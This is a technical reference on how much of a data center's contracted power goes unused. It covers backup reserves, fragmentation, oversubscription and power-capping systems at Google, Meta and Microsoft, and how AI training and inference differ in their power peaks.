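Whether a contract includes the reserve depends on where the duplicate equipment is. *Redundant Power Supply* (2024), a presentation filed with Ontario's energy regulator, describes a customer with a 20 megavolt-ampere load and two supply points, each able to carry the whole site. The utility has to set aside 40 megavolt-amperes on its stations and feeders for this customer but collects revenue for only 20. At full load, the customer would be using 100% of the capacity it pays for but 50% of the capacity set aside for it, the same ambiguity that affects the English readings.

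In other cases the data center owns the spare equipment, and the utility doesn't need to set anything aside for it. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, Argonne National Laboratory, 2026) describes a design that supplies 100 MW of computing with three 50 megavolt-ampere transformer sets and adds a fourth as a spare. The site has 200 megavolt-amperes of transformers, but with a PUE of 1.2 it would draw only 120 MW and could reasonably contract for about that much.

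Reserve equipment can therefore carry extra load under an existing contract only if the contract is for more power than the site can safely supply with one unit out of service. Four 25 MW units in a 4N/3 layout can safely supply 75 MW. With a 100 MW contract, the operator could add 25 MW by running all four units at full load, but with a 75 MW contract it could not add any.

Carrying that extra load would make the system less reliable. If one of four fully loaded units fails, the other three have to carry 133% of their rating. Microsoft's UPS units can do that for 10 seconds before the load has to come down. In a fully loaded 2N system, the surviving half would have to carry 200%. Spare capacity in an N+1 system is harder to use, because the spare unit isn't connected to any servers in normal operation.

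Data centers rarely need the reserve. In Microsoft's data, unplanned failures that took out a power supply averaged 1 hour a year and planned maintenance averaged 40 hours, together less than 0.5% of the year. By June 2023, Microsoft had cut the power it holds in reserve to zero in its most modern data centers, using software that slows or shuts down selected servers when a supply unit fails.

### Fragmentation

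Some power goes unused because the amount left in one place is too small for another rack, or because there is no floor space or cooling nearby. Engineers usually call this stranded power, although Bisnow uses the same term for power that tenants lease but never draw.

Some capacity goes unused because power equipment is sold in fixed sizes. Challa and colleagues build their designs from standard power modules that each supply 1.5, 2.5 or 5 MW of computing. A customer that needs 12 MW would get five 2.5 MW modules, or 12.5 MW. Each module is also rated for more than the load it serves. At a PUE of 1.2, a 2.5 MW module must deliver 3 MW including cooling, but it is rated at 4 megavolt-amperes. Some of that difference covers current that does no useful work, and the rest is margin.

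Installing the racks strands more power. At Meta's site, Ardestani and colleagues found an average of 26 kW left on each row-level panel. That adds up across a whole building, but an AI rack needs 49.2 kW, so the average panel can't power another one.

The main switchboards had more power to spare, an average of about 160 kW each out of 3 MW, or almost 10 MW across the site's 60 switchboards. The spare power was spread unevenly, and 13% of the switchboards had less than 50 kW to spare. Meta wanted to use the spare power to raise the power limit of every accelerator, but in a large training job the chips work in step and the slowest one holds back the rest. The switchboards with the least to spare therefore set the limit for the whole cluster. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that uneven placement strands 5% to 10% of the site's power.

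Microsoft has a similar problem on a larger scale because it installs servers in groups, typically of 20 racks, that its network design doesn't allow it to split. At 14.4 to 17.2 kW per rack, a group needs about 290 to 340 kW in one room. Zhang and colleagues simulated filling a 9.6 MW room with Microsoft's past deployments in ten different orders. Even random placement stranded less than 10% of the power, and using an optimization program to plan several deployments together typically stranded less than 4%.

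Fragmentation is thus a fairly small cause, but the power it leaves unused is hard to recover after construction. Meta could move the racks that hold support services away from crowded switchboards, but its engineers considered moving AI racks impractical because it would have meant re-laying large amounts of optical fiber and disrupting the cluster. Small amounts of leftover power could still supply equipment that needs less, such as storage or older servers. They are of little use for new AI racks, many of which also need liquid cooling.

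### Staggered peaks and hot days

A site's equipment has to be sized for busy servers on the hottest afternoon of the year. Heavy server use and extreme heat seldom coincide, so for most of the year the site draws less power than at its peak.

In the Microsoft rooms, power use at night and on weekends was 15% to 19% below the weekday peaks and stayed low for 6 to 12 hours at a time. Work that can wait could use the spare power during those hours. This power doesn't count as unused contract capacity, because the site needs it again the next morning. A continuous training run could use it only by slowing down during the day.

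Some capacity goes unused because it is set aside for cooling, which needs less power in cold weather. Meta's cooling allowance of 0.3 MW per switchboard adds up to 18 MW across the site. If winter cooling needed only half of that, 9 MW would be free for several months, long enough for many training runs. Meta's servers could use this power because they share switchboards with the cooling equipment. In buildings that supply cooling and computing separately, the spare power can't reach the racks. Vadhan and colleagues therefore recommend a shared power pool. They also recommend batteries and stored cold to move some of the cooling load to other hours.

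Part of this headroom counts as used once a site has been through a hot summer at normal load, because its recorded peak then includes most of the cooling it will ever need. Only the margin for an even hotter day still counts as unused. A site that opened in October can therefore appear to have more unused capacity than it really does until the following July.

### A 100 MW contract taken apart

The example site from the start of this reference has a 100 MW contract, equipment that can carry 80 MW, a recorded peak of 50 MW and an average draw of 45 MW. The table below breaks down the full 100 MW by cause. It is illustrative, because no real site has published such a breakdown.

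The breakdown assumes that the site has four power units of about 27 MW each in a 4N/3 layout, so it can carry at most 80 MW with one unit out of service. It also assumes that the cooling has a similar backup.

| Part of the contract | MW | Cause | What it would take to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average draw | 45 | Already in use | – |
| From average draw to recorded peak | 5 | Busy hours and hot days | Work that can slow down at those times |
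| Finished halls without servers | 10 | Slow filling | Servers |
| Leased power beyond tenants' needs | 7 | Buffers | Servers, installed by the tenants or with their consent |
| Budgets above what servers draw | 6 | Rated power | Measurement and power capping |
| Leftovers on panels and switchboards | 4 | Fragmentation | Moved racks and new cabling |
| Margin for a hotter day than any so far | 3 | Cooling design | Shared circuits and automatic controls |
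| Above the limit with one unit out | 20 | Reserve capacity | Giving up the backup, or buying more equipment |

In this example, the operator can use 17 MW as soon as it installs servers, and another 13 MW after engineering work. Using the last 20 MW would make the site less reliable unless the operator adds transformers, UPS units and cooling. If the site ran at 100 MW and one power unit failed, it would have to shed 20 MW within seconds.

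The individual entries are guesses, but some can be checked against measurements. The 4 MW of leftovers is 5% of what the equipment can carry, which is at the low end of Meta's range. Subtracting the empty halls, the leftovers and the cooling margin leaves 63 MW allocated to the servers and their normal cooling. The site's 50 MW peak is 79% of that, within the 65% to 80% range of peaks in Microsoft's full rooms.

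The split would differ at other sites. In a data center that opened last year, most of the unused power might be in finished halls. In one that has been full for years, the 10 MW in finished halls would be gone, and only the tenants' 7 MW would be available immediately. The reserve depends entirely on the contract. If the same site had contracted for 80 MW, it would have the same four power units and idle equipment, but it would need a new agreement with the utility to use the last 20 MW.

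## How do operators run more servers on the same power supply?

Power oversubscription works because thousands of servers rarely all peak at the same moment. Operators can therefore budget for the most power the servers draw together, rather than the sum of their individual peaks. When too many servers do peak at once, power capping automatically slows or stops some of them to keep a circuit, row or building under its limit.

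### Why individual peaks don't add up

Suppose a server can draw at most 500 W, draws 300 W on average, and has a standard deviation of 80 W, which measures how far its draw typically strays from the average. If *n* such servers vary independently, some will be busy while others are quiet, and the variations partly cancel:

average of the total = *n* × 300 W

standard deviation of the total = √*n* × 80 W

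A group with 100 times as many servers has 100 times the average power draw but only 10 times the standard deviation. An operator could set the power limit four standard deviations above the average, and a large group would exceed it in only about one reading in 30,000.

| Servers | Sum of individual peaks | Limit needed if servers vary independently | Limit needed if servers are correlated (ρ = 0.25) |
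|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 kW | 14 kW (70%) | 18.6 kW (93%) |
| 800 | 400 kW | 249 kW (62%) | 368 kW (92%) |
| 10,000 | 5,000 kW | 3,032 kW (61%) | 4,600 kW (92%) |

An operator that budgets 500 W per server can install 10,000 servers on a 5 MW supply. If the servers' power draws vary independently, the same supply can carry about 16,500.

Engineers express the gain as an oversubscription ratio:

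oversubscription ratio = 1 ÷ *U* − 1

*U* is the group's highest total power draw divided by the sum of its members' individual peaks. If *U* is 61%, the ratio is about 65%, which matches the extra 6,500 servers.

The last column of the table shows the effect of servers tending to be busy at the same time. If every pair of servers has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their total power is 80 W × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)). At a correlation of 0.25, 10,000 servers need a limit of 92% of their combined peak, so the operator can add only about 9% more servers. Making the group larger barely helps, because the standard deviation grows almost as fast as the total. With perfect correlation, all the servers reach 500 W together and there is no room for more. A large training run comes close to perfect correlation because its accelerators work in step.

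### Google's measurements in 2007

Fan, Weber and Barroso (2007), in *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer*, studied how much the power peaks of real servers overlap. They tracked about 5,000 Google servers for each of three services over six months, as well as a whole data center. They estimated each server's power from how busy its processor was, after checking this method against electrical measurements. They then compared each group's highest draw with the sum of its servers' individual maximums, as measured in tests.

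| Workload | Highest draw of any 40-server rack | Highest draw of the whole group | Extra servers that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 98% | 93% | 7% |
| Gmail | 92% | 86% | 16% |
| Batch data processing | Almost 100% | 90% | 11% |
| Equal mix of the three | – | 85% | 17% |
| A working data center | – | 72% | 39% |

Web search had the least room for more servers because its servers all follow the same daily traffic. The mix of services had more room than any one service because their peaks came at different times. Fan and colleagues considered it unsafe to oversubscribe a single rack because racks came so close to their maximum power.

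The 39% for the working data center is only partly a statistical effect. Such a site also contains machines under repair and machines assigned to services that haven't fully launched, and some of the headroom would disappear if Google put those machines to work.

The baseline for all these percentages is the highest draw Google could produce in its own tests. One server rated at 251 W never drew more than 145 W. An operator that had budgeted at rated power could therefore have added 80% to 130% more machines, mostly by budgeting at the tested maximum instead.

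Fan and colleagues also simulated power capping. Allowing it for 1% of the time increased the room for extra servers in the working data center from 39% to 45%, and allowing it for 2% of the time added only one more percentage point. They concluded that capping was more useful for protecting against unexpected peaks than for adding servers.

### How power capping works

Wu, Deng and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamo*, described a capping system that Facebook (now Meta) had spent three years introducing across its data centers. Facebook oversubscribed every level of its power supply. A main switchboard that could deliver 2.5 MW, for example, fed up to four smaller boards that could each carry 1.25 MW. Dynamo therefore had a controller for nearly every device with a breaker, from row-level panels up to the main switchboards. The controllers repeat the following steps:

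1. A small program on each server reports how much power it is drawing. The controller for a row-level panel collects these reports every 3 seconds and adds them up. Controllers higher up collect the totals from below every 9 seconds. If more than 20% of the servers in a group fail to report, the controller alerts staff instead of acting on the incomplete total.
2. The controller compares the total with the breaker's limit. It typically starts capping at 99% of the limit and brings the total down to about 5% below the limit. It lifts the caps only when demand has fallen below a third, lower threshold, which keeps servers from switching back and forth.
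3. The controller takes power from the least important services first. Web servers lose power before cache servers, because a few cache servers support a large number of users. Each service has a minimum below which the controller won't cut it. Within a service, the servers drawing the most power take the first cuts.
4. The chosen servers slow their processors. Their power settles at the new level in about two seconds.

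Controllers at different levels also have to coordinate which servers they slow. Suppose a board with a 300 kW limit feeds two panels, each with a planned share of 150 kW. If one panel draws 190 kW and the other 130 kW, the board is 20 kW over its limit. Dynamo cuts the full 20 kW from the panel that exceeded its share.

If capping fails, the breaker opens and cuts power to everything below it. Some equipment has a faster emergency control that acts before the breaker does. Nvidia accelerators, for example, have a "power brake" that almost halts them within 5 seconds (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024, *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*).

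### How fast capping has to be

All these steps must take effect before the overloaded breaker trips. Breakers higher in the supply trip sooner at the same percentage overload. At Facebook, a 15% overload could trip a main switchboard about as fast as a 40% overload could trip a row-level panel. At a 5% overload, a main switchboard's breaker could trip in as little as two minutes.

To compare these limits with how quickly demand changes, Wu and colleagues recorded the power draw of about 30,000 servers every 3 seconds for more than six months. Within one minute, a rack's draw could change by 32% of its normal peak-hour level, a row-level panel's by 13% and a main switchboard's by 3% (99th-percentile values, so larger swings were rare). A switchboard already at its limit could therefore overload within a minute and trip a few minutes later. Earlier research had proposed reading power every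 few minutes, which would be too slow. Facebook aimed to respond within 10 seconds and set two minutes as the longest acceptable response time.

Backup power supplies can leave even less time, only 10 seconds for the overloaded Microsoft units described in the previous section. This deadline is harder to meet with accelerators, because a cloud company's usual remote controls for them can take up to 40 seconds to take effect.

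A failure can make servers reach peak power together, as happened at Facebook's data center in Altoona, Iowa. After an outage affecting several sites, user traffic rushed back to Altoona while many servers were restarting. Power on one switchboard rose to 1.3 times its normal daily peak. Dynamo slowed three rows of servers and kept the switchboard below its limit for about 20 minutes, until the load fell.

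Facebook's Dynamo system prevented 18 potential power outages in six months, according to Wu and colleagues. This suggests that simultaneous peaks in power use were a regular problem, even though they affected only a small part of the company's fleet at a time. With this protection in place, Facebook fitted 8% more servers into one data center under the same power limits.

Capping slows servers down, and deeper power cuts slow them more. In a test on Facebook web servers, response times worsened slowly until the power cut reached about 20%, and much faster beyond that.

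Facebook also used spare power without adding servers, by turning on a faster processor mode across a data-processing cluster of several thousand machines in Oregon. The mode made the servers about 13% faster but raised their power use by about 20%, and the original power plan had no room for the increase. One switchboard then ran close to its 1,250 kW limit for most of a day, and Dynamo capped server power seven times, for between 10 minutes and 2 hours each time. A site's meter readings can therefore rise without new equipment.

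### Larger pools at Google

Google's early capping systems protected distribution units of 2 to 3 MW and allowed oversubscription of less than 10%. *Data Center Power Oversubscription with a Medium Voltage Power Plane* (Sakalkar, Kontorinis and colleagues, 2020) describes a newer design that had been running for several years and allowed 25% or more. It connects tens of megawatts of equipment to a shared supply at about 15 kilovolts, so servers anywhere on that supply can use power left over in one row.

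The larger pool accounts for only part of the gain. Google's clusters drew at most 85% of their combined peak power, which allows an oversubscription ratio of about 17%. To reach 25%, Google relied on being able to pause low-priority work, such as batch jobs, at any time. Only high-priority work then has to fit within the power supply, and it never used more than about 80% of the combined peak in any cluster.

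Google also applies different limits depending on where the power is coming from. In its new design, the utility feeds can carry about a third more than the backup generators. The numbers below, for a hypothetical site with 30 MW of generators, show how this works:

| Quantity | Power |
|---|---|
| Generator capacity | 30 MW |
| Utility feed capacity | 40 MW |
| Combined peak of the installed servers, at 25% oversubscription | 37.5 MW |
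| Highest expected total draw (85% of that) | 32 MW |
| Highest expected draw of high-priority work (80%) | 30 MW |

The site can normally run at 32 MW because the feeds have enough capacity. If both feeds fail, the generators can't carry the full load, so the software pauses low-priority work until demand falls to 30 MW or less. If some generators fail to start, the software lowers the limit further. Sakalkar and colleagues estimated that at 30% oversubscription, most clusters would pause low-priority work for at most a few percent of their time on generators. Clusters usually run on generators for no more than a few hours a year.

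Google's software reads the power meters once a second and starts capping power at 98% of the limit. It responds within 4 seconds, and in less than 2 on average. In one test, a partly filled site's power draw fell by 15% in about two seconds. When the software pauses tasks, about a third of them fail and have to start again. Accelerators may keep computing for several seconds after the software pauses the program that controls them, so Google ends those programs instead.

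If capping doesn't reduce the load enough, the generators' own controls disconnect whole rows of servers in a set order. Google sets the thresholds so that capping always acts first, because disconnecting rows stops important work as well as batch jobs.

Google's data offer only limited support for the idea that ever-larger pools allow more oversubscription. Sakalkar and colleagues calculated that putting two independently managed clusters on one supply would allow about five percentage points more oversubscription. They assumed that the clusters' power use varies independently, so its spread shrinks with the square root of the number of clusters. Google also measured two real supplies over a year. Power use had a standard deviation of 5.0% on the supply with one cluster and 4.8% on the supply with two. If the two clusters had been independent and similar in size, the second figure would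 have been about 3.5%. The two supplies ran different work, so this isn't a clean test, but the benefit in practice was small.

### Microsoft's prediction and reserve systems

Facebook and Google knew which of their own services mattered most. A cloud company that rents out servers usually doesn't know what its customers are running. One server may also host virtual machines (software computers that share hardware) for many customers, so slowing the whole server would slow an online shop as much as an overnight batch job.

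*Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (Kumbhare, Azimi and colleagues, 2020) describes Microsoft's solution. Software measures how busy each virtual machine's processor is over five weekdays. If the activity repeats on a 24-hour cycle, people are probably using the machine directly, so the software treats it as critical. It also treats machines with less than five days of data as critical. A machine-learning model then predicts whether each new virtual machine is critical, and Microsoft's scheduling software spreads critical and non-critical machines across its servers.

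When a group of servers approaches its power budget, the system first slows only the processor cores that run non-critical virtual machines. If that isn't enough, the hardware slows entire servers, usually within two seconds. Microsoft's example settings keep non-critical virtual machines at 75% or more of their full speed and limit how often slowdowns happen.

In tests on production hardware, this method allowed 12% oversubscription, compared with 6% for the best existing method. Kumbhare and colleagues estimated that the difference would save $75.5 million in construction costs at a 128 MW site. The saving falls to $28.1 million if Microsoft treats every outside customer's virtual machine as critical, since that leaves much less work it can slow. Microsoft had only begun to deploy the system when they wrote.

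Flex, the Microsoft system that Zhang and colleagues described in 2021, runs servers on the reserve power capacity. In a 4N/3 layout, this supports a third more servers. Ordinary oversubscription depends on servers peaking at different times, whereas Flex depends on power units rarely failing and on software that can reduce the load in time when one does. Services that already keep copies in other data centers are the easiest to switch off.

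Microsoft had installed its power-capping system on millions of servers across all its data centers by June 2023 and said the system had freed hundreds of megawatts. Much of the oversubscription described in these papers is therefore common practice at the largest operators.

### Meta's methods in 2026

In July 2026, Meta published *Hardware Lifecycle-Aware Power Planning in Commercial Hyperscale Datacenters* (Li, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the company has fitted about 20% more racks into its data centers worldwide without increasing their overall power footprint. The estimate covers computing, storage and AI racks. Meta has used the underlying method for more than a decade.

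Meta assigns each type of rack a power budget and revises it as more data become available. Before a new server is mass-produced, planners estimate its power use from its electrical specifications and lower the estimate based on past experience. Once servers arrive, the teams that run each service measure how much power their service needs at its highest sustainable load. About a year after mass production begins, Meta adjusts the budget to account for services peaking at different times.

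That last adjustment uses a score that Li and colleagues call CR:

CR = sum of each service's own highest draw ÷ highest combined draw at any one time

If three services each peak at 100 kW but never draw more than 250 kW together, CR is 1.2. Meta divides the servers' part of the rack budget by CR, so in this example it could fit about 20% more servers into the same supply. CR is the inverse of Google's *U*, except that it adds up the peaks of whole services rather than those of individual servers.

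The early budgets let Meta install 13% more racks than if it had planned for each rack's design power, which is the peak under the most demanding workload. The later adjustments added another 11%. The total gain averages about 20% across the whole fleet, which has a different mix of racks.

If the budget were too low, Meta would install too many racks on a circuit, capping would become frequent, and staff might have to move racks to other circuits. Meta therefore starts with a cautious budget and lowers it later.

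The way an operator arranges its servers also affects how much it can oversubscribe. If servers that peak together share one circuit, that circuit can reach its limit while the larger circuit above it has plenty of spare capacity. *SmoothOperator* (2018) addresses this by mixing services with different peak times on each circuit. Li and colleagues cite it as an example of the scheduling systems that prevent overloaded racks.

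Meta is also looking for unused power inside individual servers. Cho, Stojkovic and colleagues found in *Power Sloshing in Compound Servers for Large-Scale AI Inference Workloads* that 60% of Meta's AI inference services use less than 80% of their power limit. They also tested software that moves unused power between the chips in a server. Training leaves less room for methods like these because its accelerators run steadily and reach peak power at the same time. Li and colleagues expect lower CR values for racks dominated by accelerators.

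### What happens to the unused contract capacity

Oversubscription doesn't change contract capacity. It increases the power that a site draws beneath the same limit, so a heavily oversubscribed site has less room for additional load. The effect is easy to see at the example site with a 100 MW contract:

| | Before oversubscription | After oversubscription |
|---|---|---|
| Power budgeted for servers and their normal cooling | 63 MW | 63 MW |
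| Recorded peak | 50 MW | 63 MW |
| Unused contract capacity | 50 MW | 37 MW |

Before oversubscription, the servers and their cooling peak at 79% of their power budget. The operator can therefore add about 26% more servers of the same kind, which raises the recorded peak by 13 MW. This uses up the tenants' 7 MW buffer and the 6 MW that came from budgeting more power than the servers draw. The remaining 37 MW of unused capacity is power set aside for empty halls, spare capacity on electrical panels, the margin for hotter days and the reserve. Oversubscribing the running servers further can't recover it.

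The percentages in this section can't be added to the 35% to 60% of contract capacity that metered sites leave unused. Google's 25% is the equipment it installs beyond its generator capacity, and Meta's 20% is the extra racks it installs compared with a plan based on design power. Both companies have already used much of the room that these percentages measure, so assuming that Google could still add 25% more servers would count the same power twice.

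Oversubscription also hasn't brought sites' peak power draw up to what their grid connections allow. Many of the Texas sites described earlier belong to hyperscalers that probably already oversubscribe their buildings, yet the older sites in that sample peaked at only 40% to 50% of their authorized connection. This is probably because oversubscription makes fuller use of a building's electrical equipment, while much of the unused contract capacity is in reserve equipment, halls without servers, or parts of the site that the operator hasn't built yet.

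## How much room is left when the servers run AI?

Power oversubscription depends on servers peaking at different times, and AI training removes most of that benefit. Patel and colleagues at Microsoft found that servers training language models in production clusters peaked at 97% of their allocated power, while servers running finished models for users peaked at 79%. The spare capacity at an AI site therefore depends on which kind of work it does and whether the operator has budgeted for the accelerators' rated power or a lower figure.

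### Why training peaks coincide

A training run is a long series of steps. In each step, every accelerator runs the model forward on its own share of the data to get predictions, then backward to work out how to adjust the parameters. The accelerators then exchange results, and none can start the next step until the exchange is complete. Computing takes close to an accelerator's full power and the exchange takes much less, so the power draw of thousands of accelerators rises and falls together.

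Patel and colleagues recorded this pattern ten times a second on a server with eight Nvidia A100 accelerators. With RoBERTa, a small language model, each step lasted about a second. Power dipped slightly between the forward and backward passes, then fell further at the end of the step, to 75% of the accelerators' rated power. It fell to 50% with GPT-NeoX, a larger model, and to 20%, the accelerators' idle level, with Flan-T5. While computing, the accelerators briefly exceeded their rated power with both GPT-NeoX and Flan-T5.

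Inference has power peaks too, but they rarely coincide across servers because users send their requests at different times. A model first reads the whole prompt at once, in a short burst of heavy computing that often pushes an accelerator past its rated power. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which takes longer and draws less power because it depends mainly on the speed of the chip's memory.

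The production clusters showed the same contrast. All the percentages below are shares of the power allocated to the servers.

| Measure | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Highest draw | 97% | 79% |
| Largest jump within 2 seconds | 37.5% | 9% |
| Largest jump within 40 seconds | Not published | 11.8% |
| Usual pattern | Swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small variations |

An operator could add about 3% more training servers, or about 27% more inference servers (1 ÷ 0.79 − 1), before their combined peak reached the limit. *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023), which first reported these measurements, put the unused share for training at about 10%, even though its table gave the 97% peak. The 2024 paper corrected that share to about 3%.

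### Adding 30% more inference servers

POLCA is also the name of the control system that Patel and colleagues designed to use the spare power in inference clusters. They tested it in a simulation of one row of 40 servers, each with eight A100s. They generated simulated requests that reproduced six weeks of power readings from a production inference cluster in the summer of 2023, with an average error of less than 3%. All the simulated servers ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, because throttling slowed it more than any other model they had tested.

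The main difficulty was the 40-second delay in remote controls, because a cloud company can't always use the fast controls inside a customer's virtual machine. POLCA therefore starts to slow the accelerators well before the row reaches its limit:

1. At 80% of the limit, it slows accelerators doing low-priority work from about 1,400 MHz to 1,275 MHz.
2. At 89%, it slows them further, to 1,110 MHz. If that isn't enough, it also slows the high-priority accelerators slightly, to 1,305 MHz.
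3. At 100%, it applies the power brake, which cuts every accelerator to 288 MHz.

The 89% threshold leaves enough room for the cluster's largest recorded jump in power over 40 seconds. POLCA lifts each restriction once power has fallen five percentage points below the threshold that triggered it.

Patel and colleagues chose the settings using the first week of data and tested them on the other five. With 30% more servers in the row, POLCA never needed the power brake. High-priority work kept its full throughput, and low-priority work lost less than 2%. In their conference slides, they reported a delay of under 1.5% for the slowest 1% of high-priority requests. The design allowed the slowest 1% of low-priority requests to take up to 50% longer.

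The 30% increase in servers is slightly more than the 27% that would fit without throttling. If power grew in proportion to the number of servers, a 30% increase would bring peak power to about 103% of the limit, so the result depends on slowing some work at the busiest times.

The result comes from a simulation, and the A100 dates from 2020. Newer accelerators draw more power, and companies now use them for different models and longer prompts. The result also applies only to extra inference servers. If an operator filled the same spare power with training servers that peaked at 97% of their allocation, only about 22% more servers would fit, with no safety margin. Patel and colleagues argued in 2023 for keeping training and inference in separate clusters, because power swings from large training jobs make it hard to oversubscribe power for inference.

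### Why a training run needs a budget near its peak

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 accelerators and each training step takes one second. Each accelerator draws 1 kW for the 0.8 seconds it spends computing and 0.4 kW for the 0.2 seconds it spends exchanging results.

| | Average | Highest total draw |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators working in step | 8.8 MW | 10 MW |
| Accelerators working independently | 8.8 MW | About 8.9 MW |

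When the accelerators work in step, the cluster draws 14% more power than its average for four-fifths of every second. If they worked independently, the operator could budget for little more than the average.

Such short peaks wouldn't necessarily trip a circuit breaker. Meta's main switchboards, for example, can carry 1.2 times their rating for about 45 seconds, according to Ardestani and colleagues. In principle, an operator could therefore plan for average power and let the peaks exceed the rating, but this has two practical problems.

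First, average power draw tends to rise. Leaving an accelerator idle while it waits for the network is expensive, so engineers try to overlap the exchange with the next computation. Each improvement shortens the dips and brings the average closer to the peak, without adding servers.

The second problem is that when most of a site works on one training job, its total draw can change by many megawatts within a second or two, which can destabilize the grid and damage the site's electrical equipment. Operators reduce these swings by raising power use during the dips. Meta runs a small program on every accelerator that does meaningless arithmetic, can draw up to 800 W, and backs off when it detects that it is competing with the training job. Ardestani and colleagues found that the program removed the training pulses from the power draw of a very large cluster and slowed training by less than 3%.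 It also uses power that would otherwise be free between peaks, although those gaps are too short for other useful work.

Operators can budget for less than the highest momentary power draw, because racks in the same job peak a few milliseconds apart and each rack's power meter slightly overstates its draw. Meta took a reading every three seconds during a test job and chose a power limit at which 70% of the readings fell within the rack's budget. This raised the limit from 960 W to 1,020 W per accelerator, which made training 2% to 3% faster.

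### More accelerators at lower power

A training operator can't rely on staggered peaks, but it can lower the peak by capping every accelerator below its rated power. The last few hundred watts of each accelerator's power add relatively little speed. Before receiving its GB200 accelerators, Meta simulated large training runs at several power limits to find the best setting for a site with a fixed power supply.

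| Power limit per accelerator | Speed of each accelerator | Training throughput of the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W (rated power) | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 106% |

At 1,000 W, each accelerator is 5% slower than at 1,200 W but uses 16.7% less power, and the operator can use the saved power to run more accelerators. The slowdown is small partly because the network exchange doesn't need full power and the chip's memory runs as fast at 1,000 W as at 1,200 W. At 800 W the memory is 15% slower, and below about 1,000 W the extra accelerators no longer make up for the lost speed.

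In its final plan for the 150 MW site, Meta compared 74,000 accelerators at 1,200 W with 86,000 at 960 W. The second option needed 16% more accelerators and gave about 11% more training throughput. Meta installed about 83,000 because of other constraints, such as the number of connections on its network switches.

This adds to the 3% margin at Microsoft's training clusters. An operator whose accelerators run at full rated power could cap them below that level, add roughly 16% more accelerators and train about 11% faster within the same total power limit. It would have to buy the extra chips and find rack space. Meta has already made this gain at its own site.

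Capping a training job also takes more care than capping ordinary servers, because the accelerators work in step and the cuts have to fall evenly on them. To save 10 kW in a job with 1,000 accelerators, it is better to cut 10 W from each than 100 W from a tenth of them. Meta's control system, Dimmer, averages power readings over seven seconds and starts lowering power limits when a switchboard or panel reaches 97% of its capacity. It cuts small jobs before large ones. In a test, engineers lowered a panel's limit by 22% and started a one-minute burst of high-priority work. Dimmer cut the average power of the low-priority servers by about 7% and kept them capped for six minutes after the burst ended. Servers that lose contact with Dimmer return to a preset safe limit. Ardestani and colleagues credit the system with about 2% more throughput across the cluster.

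### Actual draw against rated power

AI servers tend to draw less than their rated power, even at their peak. Patel and colleagues tested A100 servers rated at 6.5 kW that never drew more than 5.7 kW, or 88% of the rating. Latif and colleagues trained models on a newer server with eight Nvidia H100s, rated at 10.2 kW, and recorded a peak of 8.4 kW, or 82%. An operator that budgets for rated power would leave 12% to 18% of it unused even if every server peaked at once.

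These figures seem to conflict with the 97% peak in Microsoft's training clusters. Probably either Microsoft had allocated less than rated power to those servers, or production jobs loaded them more heavily than the tests did. Patel and colleagues found that the accelerators in one production server could together exceed their combined rating by up to 500 W.

In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured the power drawn by AI jobs on H100 servers at a U.S. national laboratory, then used the readings to simulate a year of operation at two data centers. The simulated 10 MW site for training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) never drew more than 7.3 MW for its computing equipment, even when every server was busy. The simulated 1 MW inference site never drew more than 0.8 MW.

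The 73% for training is probably too low for a large training run. The jobs ran on at most 16 servers with four accelerators each, and the fine-tuning job spent part of its time moving data between the accelerators and the main processors. The image-generation job's power draw swung between about 12 kW and 48 kW on 16 servers. The simulated site ran many such jobs at once, whereas the servers in a large run would raise and lower their power together. The same H100s can run close to their 700 W rating under heavy load, since their peaks averaged 696 W in a stress test.

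Average draw is lower again. Smith and colleagues estimate it for the country's AI servers with this formula:

average draw = (draw when working × utilization) + (draw when idle × (1 − utilization))

Utilization here means the computing a server does over a year, as a share of the most it could do. Smith and colleagues assume 80% for training and 20% for inference by 2030. Inference is lower because companies need enough servers for their busiest hours. The table applies these assumptions to the H100 server above, along with their estimate that an idle server draws 20% of its rated power. It uses the server's 8.4 kW peak as the draw when working.

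| Use | Average draw | Share of rated power |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 7.1 kW | 70% |
| Inference | 3.3 kW | 32% |
| Inference, with 30% utilization and 30% idle draw | 4.7 kW | 46% |

The last row uses the assumptions from Smith and colleagues' high-energy scenario, in which U.S. data centers use 782 terawatt-hours in 2030 instead of 649, with the same equipment installed.

These assumptions are based on conversations with industry experts, and Smith and colleagues say little measured data exists to check them against. Idle power is especially uncertain. Some experts said idle servers in commercial data centers could draw as much as 50% of rated power because operators keep them ready to respond quickly. A chip company's hardware architect supported the 20% figure. The laboratory servers in Vercellino and colleagues' study drew only 12% when idle, counting just the processors and accelerators.

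Meta's experience suggests why servers in use might draw more power than servers in tests. Cho and colleagues found that an H100 drops to a fifth of its top clock speed when no model is loaded, but returns to full speed as soon as an operator loads one, even if nobody is sending it requests.

An inference site can have low average power use and still need most of its power capacity at busy times, so the average is a poor guide to how many more servers would fit.

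### Newer tools for inference

Since POLCA, much of the work on inference has focused on moving power between parts of a server or between racks. A typical Meta inference server gives each of its eight accelerators a fixed limit of 1 kW and its main processor 300 W. Cho and colleagues found that in more than 60% of servers, between 20% and 40% of an accelerator's allowance went unused and could have gone to other accelerators in the same server. Some services are limited by the main processor, and others by the accelerators.

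Cho and colleagues' software checks the accelerator's load ten times a second. If the load is low, the software lowers the accelerator's clock speed one step at a time. If the load jumps, it restores full speed at once. When the whole server is short of power, the main processor gets whatever power the accelerator isn't using. They tested this on servers that combine one H100 with one processor. Under tight power limits, the servers handled up to 1.83 times as many requests per watt as with the standard settings.

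They also tested how much power the software would save when the server wasn't short of it, using a one-hour run with changing demand. A cautious setting saved 11%, and the slowest requests missed their target time in 5% of the intervals measured, compared with 4% under the standard settings. A more aggressive setting saved 24% but missed the target in 14% of intervals. The savings disappeared near full load, where the software has to run everything at top speed. The savings would therefore lower an inference site's electricity bill much more than its recorded peak power, and wouldn't by themselves make room for 11% more servers.

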